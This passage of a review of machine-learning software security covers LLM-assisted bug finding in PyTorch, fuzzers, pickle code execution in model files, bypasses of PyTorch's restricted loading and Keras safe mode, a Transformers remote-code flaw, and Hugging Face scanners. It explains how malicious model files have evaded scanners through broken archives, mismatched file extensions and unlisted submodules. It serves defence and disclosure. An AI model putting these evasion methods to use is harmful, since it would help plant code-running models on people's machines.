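The analysis agent compares the properties in Φ with the code in Γ. Here it should detect that the C++ code doesn't check the number of dimensions. The same notation covers Python, C++ and CUDA, so the agent can compare a rule in one language with code in another. But the agent relies on the language model's judgement, and code it doesn't flag may still contain bugs.

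### What PHOENIX found in PyTorch

The team ran each example ten times against PyTorch's nightly version, the daily build of its newest code. For comparison, it also ran full scans with Bandit and the Clang Static Analyzer. The last column below is based on an assumed ten minutes for a person to check each alarm.

| Tool | Alarms | Real bugs | False alarms | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
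| PHOENIX | 36 | 31 | 5 (14%) | 6 |
| Bandit | 172 | 1 | 171 (99%) | 29 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 218 | 0 | 218 (100%) | 36 |

At ten minutes per alarm, a maintainer would spend 65 hours checking the alarms from the two older tools and find one bug. Checking PHOENIX's alarms would take six hours and turn up 31 bugs, or about 12 minutes per bug. Ten minutes may be too little for a subtle mismatch between Python and CUDA, but even at an hour per alarm, checking PHOENIX's alarms would take 36 hours. These figures leave out the cost of running the language model.

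Bandit did poorly partly because it is designed to look for risky coding patterns in Python programs, and it flagged commands and settings that PyTorch uses harmlessly internally. The Clang Static Analyzer often warned about memory errors that checks elsewhere in the framework already prevented.

Yang and colleagues themselves judged which alarms were real, but PyTorch's maintainers have confirmed 26 of the 31 bugs and merged 20 of the team's fixes. Even if the five unconfirmed bugs were all false alarms, 72% of PHOENIX's alarms would still be correct.

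This test doesn't show how many bugs PHOENIX missed. Yang and colleagues measured how many of PHOENIX's alarms were real, whereas Shiri Harzevili and colleagues measured how many known bugs the older tools found. An analyser could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so PHOENIX's 31 out of 36 is not comparable with the older tools' six out of 410.

Nine of the bugs were in CPU code, seven in CUDA code, two in the code for Apple's GPUs and 13 elsewhere. One of the CPU bugs affected the gradients for average pooling over three-dimensional data. In the affected memory layout, each sample in a batch takes up depth × height × width × channels values, but the code left out the depth when it calculated where a sample begins. With a depth of 4, it would place the start of the second sample a quarter of the way to its true position, inside the first sample. The program would keep running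 and train the model with the wrong gradients.

Missing parentheses caused a bug in the CUDA code. Processes that share GPU memory signal each other through numbered channels, and the highest permitted channel number depends on the size of the signalling area, *S* bytes, and the number of processes, *n*. The limit should have been *S* / (4 × *n*). Without the parentheses, C++ works from left to right and computes (*S* / 4) × *n*, which is *n*² times the correct limit. With eight processes, the check would accept channel numbers up to 64 times the correct limit, and using an invalid one could access memory outside the signalling area. In the Apple code, PyTorch read the first message in an error list before checking that the list existed and wasn't empty.

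Not all of the 31 bugs PHOENIX reported are security flaws. The pooling bug gives wrong answers, but an attacker gains little from it. The channel bug could lead to an invalid memory access, but the program's own author normally chooses the channel number. Other bugs involve inefficient algorithms or faulty diagnostic information. The more serious bugs include unsafe construction of system commands, which can be very dangerous if an outsider supplies part of the command.

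The team then removed parts of PHOENIX to measure what each contributed:

| Version | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 31 | 5 |
| Without CWE entries | 8 | 3 |
| Without past PyTorch fixes | 23 | 2 |
| Without summaries | 27 | 3 |
| Without fetched code | 17 | 26 |

When the generation agent had to work without real code, it invented files and details, and 60% of the alarms were false. The two sets of examples seem to have led to entirely separate bugs. The 8 bugs found without CWE entries and the 23 found without past fixes add up to the 31 found with both sets, and the false alarms also add up to the same total, 5. The 16 general CWE entries led to almost three times as many bugs as the 40 fixes from PyTorch's own history, perhaps because PyTorch's developers had already dealt with the bugs most similar to those they had fixed.

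### What fuzzers find instead

Fuzzers had a better record on frameworks than conventional static analysers did. *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) starts from the C++ side of the boundary between Python and C++. Python functions don't have to declare their argument types, so earlier fuzzers needed people to describe valid inputs. The native kernels do declare theirs, and IvySyn uses those declarations to generate inputs automatically. It runs the framework's own tests until they reach a kernel, then calls that kernel repeatedly with unusual arguments, such as tensors of random dimensions, empty lists and extreme numbers. After a crash, it tries to write a short Python program that causes the same crash, to show that a user could trigger the bug.

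IvySyn tested 1,159 kernels in TensorFlow and PyTorch and crashed 184 of them. It produced Python programs that reproduce 135 of the crashes. In PyTorch, nearly all the crashes it could not reproduce this way were in kernels that Python cannot call. The libraries' developers fixed 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities that IvySyn found, and 39 received CVE numbers. Tensors with random dimensions triggered 46 of the 135 reproducible crashes, more than any other kind of input, which fits the pattern of missing shape checks in these libraries.

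Christou and colleagues examined 55 of the crashes, all involving an invalid memory access, to judge how serious they were. In 28, the kernel followed a null pointer, which can stop a program but gives an attacker no direct way to read or change its memory. In the other 27, the kernel read or wrote elsewhere in memory, and an attacker who controlled the address might be able to steal or corrupt data.

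Type information made a large difference in the number of crashes found. On 308 TensorFlow kernels, IvySyn found 80 crashes over five runs, while Atheris, a general coverage-guided fuzzer for Python, found 47. With IvySyn's type information, Atheris found 64, but a run took about 85 hours, compared with nine for IvySyn.

IvySyn detects only crashes, so it would miss a pooling function that returns the wrong gradients. Running the same calculation in several frameworks and comparing the answers can catch such bugs. *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs* (Deng, Meng and colleagues, 2023) does this with a tool named TensorScope, which covers 1,658 functions in six frameworks. The team found 257 bugs, 230 of them new, and received eight CVE numbers. Eighty of the bugs caused no crash. In one case, a program that converts models to PyTorch changed 16-bit numbers to 64-bit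 ones, and nine of the ten results in a test no longer matched TensorFlow's. The team exploited such differences to lower the accuracy of three converted models by 2.3% to 3.5%, a drop that an owner might easily attribute to the conversion itself.

More recent fuzzers generate whole models. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (Zou, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuzzer that favours models that combine operations in varied ways but still run quickly. It found 19 new crashes and 175 cases of inconsistent or undefined results in TensorFlow, PyTorch and the Chinese framework MindSpore. Speed matters because a fuzzer has limited time. With one of the older tools examined in the paper, it took an average of 794 seconds to find a bug using large models and 110 seconds using small ones.

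Yang and colleagues compared PHOENIX with two fuzzers that use language models. TitanFuzz uses a model to write programs that call the framework's functions. WhiteFox uses one model to read the source code of the framework's compiler and describe what triggers each optimization, then generates tests to match. Both ran on GPT-5.4, as PHOENIX did. TitanFuzz found 12 bugs and WhiteFox found 15. Seven of the bugs were the same, so together they found 20 different ones.

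Only one of the 20 bugs found by the two fuzzers was among PHOENIX's 31, for a total of 50 distinct bugs. Using PHOENIX alone would have missed 19 of them, and using only the fuzzers would have missed 30. The fuzzers mostly found missing input checks and numerical errors, which produce a crash or a visibly wrong result.

PHOENIX can examine code that the tester can't run. It found two bugs in the code for Apple GPUs, even though the team's computer had Nvidia GPUs. A fuzzer could have triggered the channel bug only if several processes were sharing GPU memory in a particular arrangement. Because the methods found so few of the same bugs, PyTorch probably contains many more that none of the three tools found.

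### Rules for code that uses the frameworks

Most researchers who train models never edit PyTorch's C++ code. They are more likely to make mistakes in their own scripts, where a simple analyser can be quite effective. Semgrep is a static analysis tool that searches code for patterns, which look much like the code they are meant to find. *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* describes 11 rules that the security company Trail of Bits wrote in 2022 for common misuses of machine learning libraries.

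Five of the rules warn about functions that can run code hidden in stored or transmitted objects. One covers NumPy's `load` function, which opens pickle files only if the programmer sets `allow_pickle` to true. Python also accepts a positive number in place of `True`, so the rule checks for both and catches `allow_pickle=1`, which a search for `allow_pickle=True` would miss. Another rule flags four functions in PyTorch's distributed package that send Python objects between machines. Their names, such as `broadcast_object_list`, do not show that they use pickle, although PyTorch's documentation warns about it.

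A sixth rule concerns unsafe reading of XML in pandas, and the remaining five catch ordinary mistakes. For example, PyTorch can load training data with several worker processes, and in older versions each worker started with an identical copy of NumPy's random number generator. A researcher who used it to vary her images would get the same variations from every worker. The model would train on less varied data than she intended, without any error message.

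These rules take little compute and are easy to read, and a team can add its own whenever a reviewer finds a new mistake. But they flag a function without establishing who controls its input. A call to `broadcast_object_list` produces the same warning on a sealed network as on an open one. To distinguish the two, an analyser would have to trace the data back to its origin, such as a network socket. The NumPy rule also can't match a setting that the program reads from a configuration file at run time.

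### General AI models as auditors

PHOENIX breaks the work into narrow steps, partly because Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often invented code when it had to search and analyse in one pass. Newer general models can audit a whole project with much less scaffolding. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so they could secure their software. The review distinguishes between finding a flaw and exploiting it by working out an input that turns it into an attack. It estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on exploitation.

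The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In April, the number of serious vulnerabilities published across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so a surge in spending could explain much of the increase. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview reported one minor vulnerability and four false alarms. Other AI tools had already scanned curl, and its lead maintainer saw no sign that the new model did better than those tools.

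Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Because it is good at writing exploits, it can test suspected bugs before reporting them. This combines the two methods that Yang and colleagues compared, since the model reads the code to find a likely fault and then runs an input to confirm it. Testing first could save maintainers a lot of time, because almost all of the 65 hours in the earlier calculation went on alarms that a working test would have ruled out.

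Epoch AI's examples come from companies that make browsers, security products and cloud services, and none involves a machine learning framework. PHOENIX therefore gives more direct evidence of what AI-led auditing can do for PyTorch, even though it uses an older model. The bugs it found had survived years of testing in one of the most widely used frameworks, so stronger models would probably find more.

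### From searching for bugs to proving their absence

A clean report, even from a good auditor, doesn't prove that the code is safe. Formal verification aims to provide that proof. Someone states a property precisely, for example that a program never reads outside its memory, and then proves mathematically that it holds for every permitted input. Until recently this took experts years, so few projects attempted it. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models suit the task unusually well because a small program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid proof. A model that makes things up wastes time but cannot easily get a false result accepted.

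*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest demonstration so far, in which Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, and the proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

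As the Russian technology site OpenNET explains in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements that no input would cause a failure, and Claude then tried to prove them. Where a statement was false, trying to prove it exposed a bug. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser.

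EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the no-crash guarantees cover only inputs under 64 megabytes at 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library. Code that no fuzz test reaches remains unproved. The guarantees also assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

For machine learning software, small parsers that read images or other files from strangers look like the best candidates. They resemble the libraries in the project, and Xiao and colleagues found most of their early bugs in such code. A framework's kernels would be much harder, because many run on GPUs with thousands of threads at once, and model files are often many times larger than 64 megabytes. Proving that a kernel never crashes also would not show that its answers are right. The pooling function with the missing depth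 could pass, because the memory it read was valid, though it belonged to the wrong sample. To rule out that bug, someone would first have to specify exactly what the function should compute, including how the tensor is laid out in memory.

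## Model files that run code when loaded

Loading a pickle file would be unsafe even if the parser had no memory errors, because the format is designed to run code. Pickle can save almost any Python object, including objects of classes that researchers define themselves. Python can rebuild some of these objects only by calling a function, so the file has to name the function and supply its arguments.

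### How pickle rebuilds an object

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. The machine keeps values on a stack, adding and removing them at the top. Most instructions put a number or a piece of text on the stack, or combine values already there. A few import a Python function or class by name, and a few others call it.

The complex number 3 + 4i is a harmless example. Apart from some bookkeeping, Python needs six instructions to rebuild it:

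| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports Python's built-in `complex` | `complex` |
| BINFLOAT | Adds the number 3.0 | `complex`, 3.0 |
| BINFLOAT | Adds the number 4.0 | `complex`, 3.0, 4.0 |
| TUPLE2 | Joins the top two values into a pair | `complex`, (3.0, 4.0) |
| REDUCE | Calls `complex` with the pair as its arguments | 3 + 4i |
| STOP | Returns the top value to the program | Empty |

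`complex` only builds a number, but the machine would handle any other function the same way. GLOBAL takes a name from the file and can normally import anything installed on the computer. REDUCE calls whatever function the earlier instructions put on the stack. When a program saves an object, the object's `__reduce__` method supplies the function and arguments (Kellas, Li and colleagues, *PickleBall*, 2025), so the file's creator chooses both.

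The call happens during loading, so a program that checks the finished object runs too late to stop it. The file can also return a working model, so the user may notice nothing. Some instructions are dangerous even without a call. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DITTO* that the instructions for adding list items or setting dictionary entries can change objects outside the model, including ones that Python relies on.

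### PyTorch's restricted mode

Loading a PyTorch checkpoint requires very little of pickle's ability to run code. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a saved checkpoint is a ZIP archive that stores the tensors' numbers as raw bytes in separate files. A pickle file in the same archive, `data.pkl`, records how the numbers fit together. The maintainers recommend saving only a state dict, a dictionary that maps each parameter's name to its tensor. Loading one requires building a dictionary and calling a few PyTorch functions that attach the numbers to their shapes and types.

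By default, `torch.load` used to pass `data.pkl` to Python's ordinary pickle machine, which could import and call anything. In November 2022, PyTorch 1.13 added a `weights_only` option. With it on, PyTorch runs its own version of the pickle machine, which looks up each name in a list of permitted functions and classes instead of importing it. If the name isn't on the list, loading stops with an error. The original list, in PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, covered simple values such as numbers and text, containers such as lists and dictionaries, and PyTorch's own tensor types.

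The option was off by default for two years. Version 2.4 began warning users that the default would change, and version 2.6 turned the option on. mikaylagawarecki announced the change in *BC-Breaking Change* in November 2024, calling the old default "inherently unsafe" and mentioning an intern's sabotage of training at ByteDance as a recent example.

Under the new default, state dicts of plain tensors still loaded, but complete models saved as Python objects did not. The error message gives two solutions, both meant only for files the user trusts: adding the missing function to the list or turning the restriction off. Turning the restriction off is easier and works for almost any file.

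Kellas and colleagues measured how often users would face that choice. They examined 1,426 popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that the restricted mode blocks. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries turn the restriction off for their users. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this because its models won't load otherwise.

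Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that gives each library its own list of allowed functions. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions its models need, then blocks all others during loading. In a test on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models, it stopped every malicious one and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. Many of the failures were object-detection models. Qin and colleagues note that PickleBall could not load 36 of the 51 models from the YOLO family. An attacker might also be able to do harm by combining allowed functions.

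### How attackers could get around the restriction

Zhou and Song (2025), two security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, report in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* that they achieved remote code execution with the restricted mode on. In that mode, `torch.load` still accepted TorchScript files. TorchScript is a PyTorch format that stores a model's computation along with its weights, so that a C++ program can run the model without Python. Zhou and Song found several vulnerabilities in TorchScript. The flaw that let them run code received the number CVE-2025-32434.

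Alexander Lent linked the flaw to a different format, PyTorch's old `.tar` files, in a comment on Hanwate's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), a report in Red Hat's bug tracker. He wrote that PyTorch could load these files only in the unsafe way, and did so even when the user had asked for the restricted mode. Fedora, a Linux distribution, prepared a patch for its PyTorch package that makes the loader stop with an error in that case.

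In both accounts, `torch.load` passed the file to code that the restriction did not cover, so nothing checked the file against the list of allowed functions. PyTorch's maintainers had secured the main loading route but overlooked others that they kept for compatibility. A reviewer could have found the `.tar` route by listing every format that `torch.load` accepts and testing each one with the restriction on.

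PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and made restricted mode the default. Users of earlier versions who had turned the mode on themselves wrongly believed it protected them, but they had good reason to trust it because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe. The documentation for Bandit's *B614*, a rule that flags risky uses of `torch.load`, also recommends restricted mode as a safe alternative.

Zhou later found CVE-2026-24747, a memory corruption flaw in the restricted machine itself. The GitHub Advisory Database describes two missing checks. SETITEM, the instruction that stores a dictionary entry, also worked on objects that were not dictionaries. A file could also declare more numbers for a tensor than it contained, and code that relies on the declared size can go past the end of the data. Both are the same kind of mistake as the missing rank check in TensorFlow.

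A filter for a format as powerful as pickle has to cover every route into the loader and permit only instructions that are safe with any input. The restricted mode is still a large improvement over the old default, because an attacker now has to exploit a bug, which the maintainers can fix.

PyTorch's maintainers have become more cautious about what they promise. In October 2025 they added a statement that the restricted mode does not prevent denial of service and that memory corruption "might still be possible". They also warned that a file can load correctly but cause trouble later. For example, a sparse tensor stores only its nonzero values and their positions, and a false position can make a later calculation read or write out of bounds. According to the current page for *torch.load*, the restricted mode now always checks these positions. The maintainers still warn users on that page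 never to load data from an untrusted source, even though the restriction is now the default.

### Keras and the limits of safe mode

Keras is a library for building neural networks from ready-made layers, often on top of TensorFlow. Its `.keras` files are archives that hold the weights and a `config.json` file describing the layers, and they don't depend on pickle. JSON is a plain text format for names, numbers and lists, and it contains no instructions.

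Keras model files can contain code because of the Lambda layer, which applies a Python function that the model's author wrote. Keras saves the layer by storing the function's compiled code in the file. The security company JFrog describes a vulnerability, CVE-2024-3660, in which an attacker hides code in a Lambda layer and it runs when someone loads the model. Keras's safe mode is meant to reject unsafe Lambda layers.

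In March 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-1550* described a way around safe mode that didn't need a Lambda layer. Keras uses names in `config.json` to find the Python code for each layer. An attacker could edit the file to name any Python module and function, along with its arguments, and Keras would import and call the function, much as pickle does with its GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions. Corgea's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* lists Keras 3.9 as the first fixed version.

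That fix was also incomplete. OSV's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* explains that an attacker could pass harmful arguments to Keras's own functions. This let the attacker overwrite files on the victim's computer, which often leads to code execution. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025), the flaw affected versions 3.0.0 through 3.10.0, including the version that contained the earlier fix.

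Keras's developers had to deal first with code inside the model file, then with functions from outside Keras, and then with Keras's own functions. A list of trusted functions protects users only if each function is harmless with every argument the file can supply. That is realistic for a short list of functions that build tensors, but much harder for a whole library, which also has to download data and write files.

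### A format without instructions

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a format that stores tensors and almost nothing else. A file has three parts. The first 8 bytes hold the length of the header. The header is a piece of JSON that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. For example, take a file with two tensors of 4-byte numbers, `b` with shape [3] and `w` with shape [2, 3]. Written without spaces, its header takes up 112 bytes:

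| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 112, the length of the header |
| 8–119 | The header, which places `b` at bytes 0 to 12 of the data and `w` at bytes 12 to 36 |
| 120–131 | The three numbers of `b` |
| 132–155 | The six numbers of `w` |

To load `w`, a program reads the header, multiplies 2 × 3 × 4 to get 24 bytes, checks that the declared positions are 24 bytes apart and uses the bytes between them. No field can name a function or class, and the number type must come from a short fixed list. The header may include notes, but the library only returns them as text. An attacker who controls every byte of the file can still choose only names, shapes and numbers, unless the code that reads the file has a bug.

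The code that reads safetensors files is small enough for outsiders to examine thoroughly. In 2023 Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. The auditors found no serious flaw that led to code execution, but they did find imprecise wording in the specification and missing checks that allowed a single file to be valid in two formats. Someone could have approved such a file as harmless safetensors data before another program opened it in the other format. The developers fixed both problems.

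Safetensors has since joined the PyTorch Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* compares the format's header to a table of contents. The format protects only the step of reading the weights. It can't show whether someone has trained hidden behaviour into a model, and most programs need other files to run one.

Even conversion to safetensors carries a risk, because a program has to open the old file first. Hugging Face runs a service that converts models for their owners. The Hacker News reported that researchers at the security company HiddenLayer could take over the service by submitting a malicious model for conversion. An attacker could then have replaced other people's models during conversion, or proposed changes to any repository on the site in the conversion bot's name.

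### The Hugging Face flaw of June 2026

Transformers is Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. Its `from_pretrained` function downloads the weights and a `config.json` file that describes the model. Some models also come with their own Python code, which the library is supposed to run only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. Many organisations forbid that setting and treat models that load without it as safe.

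Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes CVE-2026-4372, which let a model run code with the setting off:

1. Transformers copied every field in `config.json` into its own settings, including private ones that outsiders were never supposed to control.
2. One private setting chose the code for attention, the calculation that relates the words in a text to one another.
3. If the value looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, Transformers treated it as a package of faster attention code and downloaded it.
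4. Transformers then imported the package, and Python runs a package's start-up code on import.

Storing the weights in safetensors format made no difference. The developers had seen part of the danger, since they discarded the public version of the attention setting when it came from a downloaded file. But they kept the private version, which controlled the download. Pluto's researchers found the gap by tracing data from the downloaded file through the library, much as a static analyser would.

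The flaw appeared in version 4.56.0, in August 2025. Pluto reported it on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released a fix in version 5.3.0 nine days later. The release notes mentioned the fix in one line. The CVE entry followed on 24 May, and Pluto published its account on 4 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations.

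Far fewer people were at risk than the 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions that Pluto counts while the flaw was open. The attack worked only if the user had also installed an optional package named `kernels`, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Automated systems also download the same packages repeatedly. Pluto is right, though, that many users of `kernels` run GPU servers, which tend to hold valuable credentials. Pluto proposed a severity score of 9.6, which Hugging Face lowered to 7.8. For comparison, the US National Vulnerability Database gave PyTorch's CVE-2025-32434 a score of 9.8.

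Transformers now ignores two private settings in downloaded files and requires `trust_remote_code` before it loads attention code from outside Hugging Face's official collection. The second change is probably more useful, because it would stop the import even if an attacker found another way to change the setting. Pluto recommends a stricter rule that accepts only approved fields, since a list of forbidden ones fails when somebody adds a new dangerous setting and forgets to include it.

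Pluto also advises operators to load models in an isolated container without credentials or outgoing network access. Blocking the network would have stopped this attack at the third step if the operator had already copied the model's files into the container. Removing the credentials would limit the damage from many other loading flaws, including those in PyTorch and Keras.

PyTorch has tightened a similar function, `torch.hub.load`, which downloads a model together with its code. Before version 2.11, the function by default only displayed a warning when the code came from a repository that wasn't on the trusted list. It now asks the user to confirm before it runs such code, according to PyTorch's release notes.

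### How common pickle still is

Pickle has become uncommon among popular new models. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of them. The most popular one, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

Older models rely on pickle much more. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues surveyed 16,661 repositories of any age with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Of these, 44.9% contained a pickle model, and 21% of models were available only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. The newer survey's figure of 9.3% doesn't show a decline, because that survey leaves out every model from before July 2025, and many of those remain popular. Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).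 Neither survey covers the many with few downloads.

Download figures suggest heavier use, but they are harder to interpret. Repositories that contain pickle files had about 500 million downloads a month in early 2023 and 2.1 billion in March 2025. About 1.7 billion of the March 2025 downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and many of those users may never have opened the pickle file. More than 400 million were from repositories that offered only pickle, so those users had no safer file to choose.

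After converting a model to safetensors, owners often keep the pickle file so that older programs can still load the model. A program that loads the pickle file gets no protection from the safetensors copy.

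## Scanning model files on Hugging Face

Hugging Face still accepts pickle files because many models depend on them. To reduce the risk, it scans what people upload and publishes the results on its website.

### What happens after an upload

Every change to a repository triggers a scan of its files with ClamAV, Cisco's open-source antivirus program, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Hugging Face also uses four other scanners. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, name all five:

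| Scanner | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| ClamAV | Known malware in any kind of file |
| Picklescan | Dangerous imports in pickle files |
| JFrog's scanner | Code inside model files, and signs that the code is harmful |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats |
| VirusTotal | Warnings from dozens of antivirus programs |

According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, ClamAV did not cover pickle attacks, but Cisco has since extended it to detect them in common model formats.

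A visitor to the repository sees an "ok" or "infected" badge beside each file that has been successfully scanned. A file has no badge if its scan is waiting or running, or has failed. For pickle files, the site also lists the functions and classes they import and highlights any that look suspicious. If any file seems unsafe, the site warns visitors but leaves them to decide whether to trust the model. A researcher whose script downloads the model directly may never see the warning.

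### How Picklescan reads a file

Hugging Face built its own pickle scanner before it joined the open-source Picklescan project. Picklescan uses a standard Python module, `pickletools`, to decode each instruction in a file without running it. Whenever an instruction imports a function or class, the scanner records its name. For a file that only rebuilds the complex number 3 + 4i, it would record only `complex`.

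The scanner then compares the names with a list of dangerous functions, such as those that run system commands. Some import instructions contain the name, but others take it from the stack, so the scanner also has to track text that earlier instructions put there.

This method shows which functions a file uses but not what it does with them. For example, Python's `getattr` fetches part of an object by name, and an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) points out that Hugging Face's Transformers library also uses it in the training settings files it saves automatically. A scanner that flags `getattr` will therefore flag many harmless files, and one that ignores it may miss an attack. JFrog's scanner tries to avoid this problem by analysing the code it finds for signs of harmful use, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.

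### How many malicious models surveys have found

In an early large survey, *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Hou and colleagues ran their own tool, MalHug, for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese financial company Ant Group. MalHug turns a suspicious pickle file into readable Python code without running the file. It then traces how data moves through the code, for example from a function that reads system information to one that sends data over the network.

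MalHug detected 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about one in 7,800. Seventy-six used pickle or a related format, and 15 were Keras models with harmful Lambda layers. It also detected nine datasets with malicious loading scripts, the Python programs that prepare a dataset when someone loads it. One script stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Several models gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer, but some of the code counted as malicious came from researchers demonstrating an attack. MalHug may also have missed malicious models, because there was no complete list to check its results against.

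The first stage of the scan flagged 4,639 uses of risky functions and features in models and dataset scripts. `getattr` accounted for 91.2% of them, and the team found no malicious use of it.

Pradhan and colleagues cite a later scan with ModelTracer, a tool that loads each model and monitors its behavior. The scan found 14 malicious models among 12,793, or about one in 900. The two surveys used different samples and methods, so this doesn't necessarily mean attacks had become more common. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes a much larger commercial effort, for which the company extended Guardian to trace the possible execution paths of code in a model file.

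Malicious models are so rare that even a good scanner will produce mostly false alarms. At the rate Zhao and colleagues found, a million models would include about 129 malicious ones. A scanner that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so nearly 99% of its warnings would be wrong. Ohayon and colleagues report that about 98% of Hugging Face's "unsafe" labels are false alarms. Users who see that many false warnings may start to ignore them.

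### How the scanners perform in tests

Ohayon and colleagues tested several scanners on two collections of pickle-based models. They gathered the first from Hugging Face and labelled 79 files as malicious and 648 as harmless. The second came from the PickleBall project of Kellas and colleagues.

| Scanner | Malicious files caught, first set | Harmless files flagged, first set | Malicious files caught, PickleBall set | Harmless files flagged, PickleBall set |
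|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | 97% | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| Fickling | 57% | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| ClamAV | 4% | 0.2% | 27% | 1% |
| VirusTotal | 8% | 0.2% | 8% | 7% |

Picklescan caught nearly all the malicious files in both sets, but it also flagged every harmless file in the first. That set may contain an unusual number of harmless files with suspicious imports, so the 100% false positive rate is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. The VirusTotal result is probably too low because the researchers sent the service only each file's hash, which can match only a file it already knows.

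They also tested ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, and reported that it flagged every file in both sets. But Kellas and colleagues had found that it wrongly flagged only 16 of their 252 harmless models. The two teams may have run the tool or interpreted its output differently.

Ohayon and colleagues propose replacing lists of functions with a machine learning classifier that counts how often each type of instruction appears in a file and learns which mixtures are typical of attacks. The best version caught 87.5% of malicious files in the first set and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless ones. Trained on the first set and tested on the PickleBall files, it caught 93% of the malicious files but flagged 39% of the harmless ones. The classifier seems to have partly learned what files in the first set look like.

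### Three ways to miss an attack

JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three flaws in Picklescan that let malicious files pass as safe. The developers fixed all three in version 0.0.31.

The first flaw was an incomplete list of forbidden packages and functions. Picklescan compared module names exactly, so a file could avoid detection by using a submodule of a forbidden package, according to JFrog's *XRAY-720930* (2025). Matching submodules fixes this, but the list still has to include every dangerous package. Pradhan and colleagues note that more than a hundred packages on PyPI can run code for their caller. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed nine malicious files, five of them because they used functions that weren't on its list.

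A scanner can also parse a file differently from the program that loads it. Picklescan relied on a file's extension to determine its type. GCVE's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025) explains that an ordinary pickle file with a PyTorch extension could therefore escape the check and still run its code when loaded. ModelScan missed one of the nine files because it stopped reading at the first STOP instruction, and the harmful part came later. Python's normal loader would have stopped there too, but another program could load the rest.

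The third flaw involved the checksums that PyTorch's ZIP checkpoint archives include to detect damage. Picklescan could fail on an archive with a wrong checksum, while PyTorch ignored the error and loaded the file, according to SC Media.

Attackers had already used broken files in this way. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded them. According to PromptRiskDB's *Malicious Models on Hugging Face*, someone seems to have damaged the files on purpose. Python carries out a file's instructions in order, so the harmful code ran before the loader reached the damaged part and failed. Picklescan needed an intact file, so it didn't flag them. Hugging Face removed the models and changed Picklescan to catch this trick, but the flaw with ZIP checksums remained.

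It would be safer to treat a file as dangerous if the scanner can't finish reading it. A scanner should also identify file types the same way the loader does, or try every type the loader accepts.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* gives all three flaws a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. That seems high for mistakes in a scanner, because an attacker still has to persuade someone to load the file, and PyTorch's restricted mode would block many such files. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the technical impact of the file extension flaw as only "partial". The flaws are still serious for an organisation that lets staff load any model that passes the scan.

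### Forbidden functions and permitted functions

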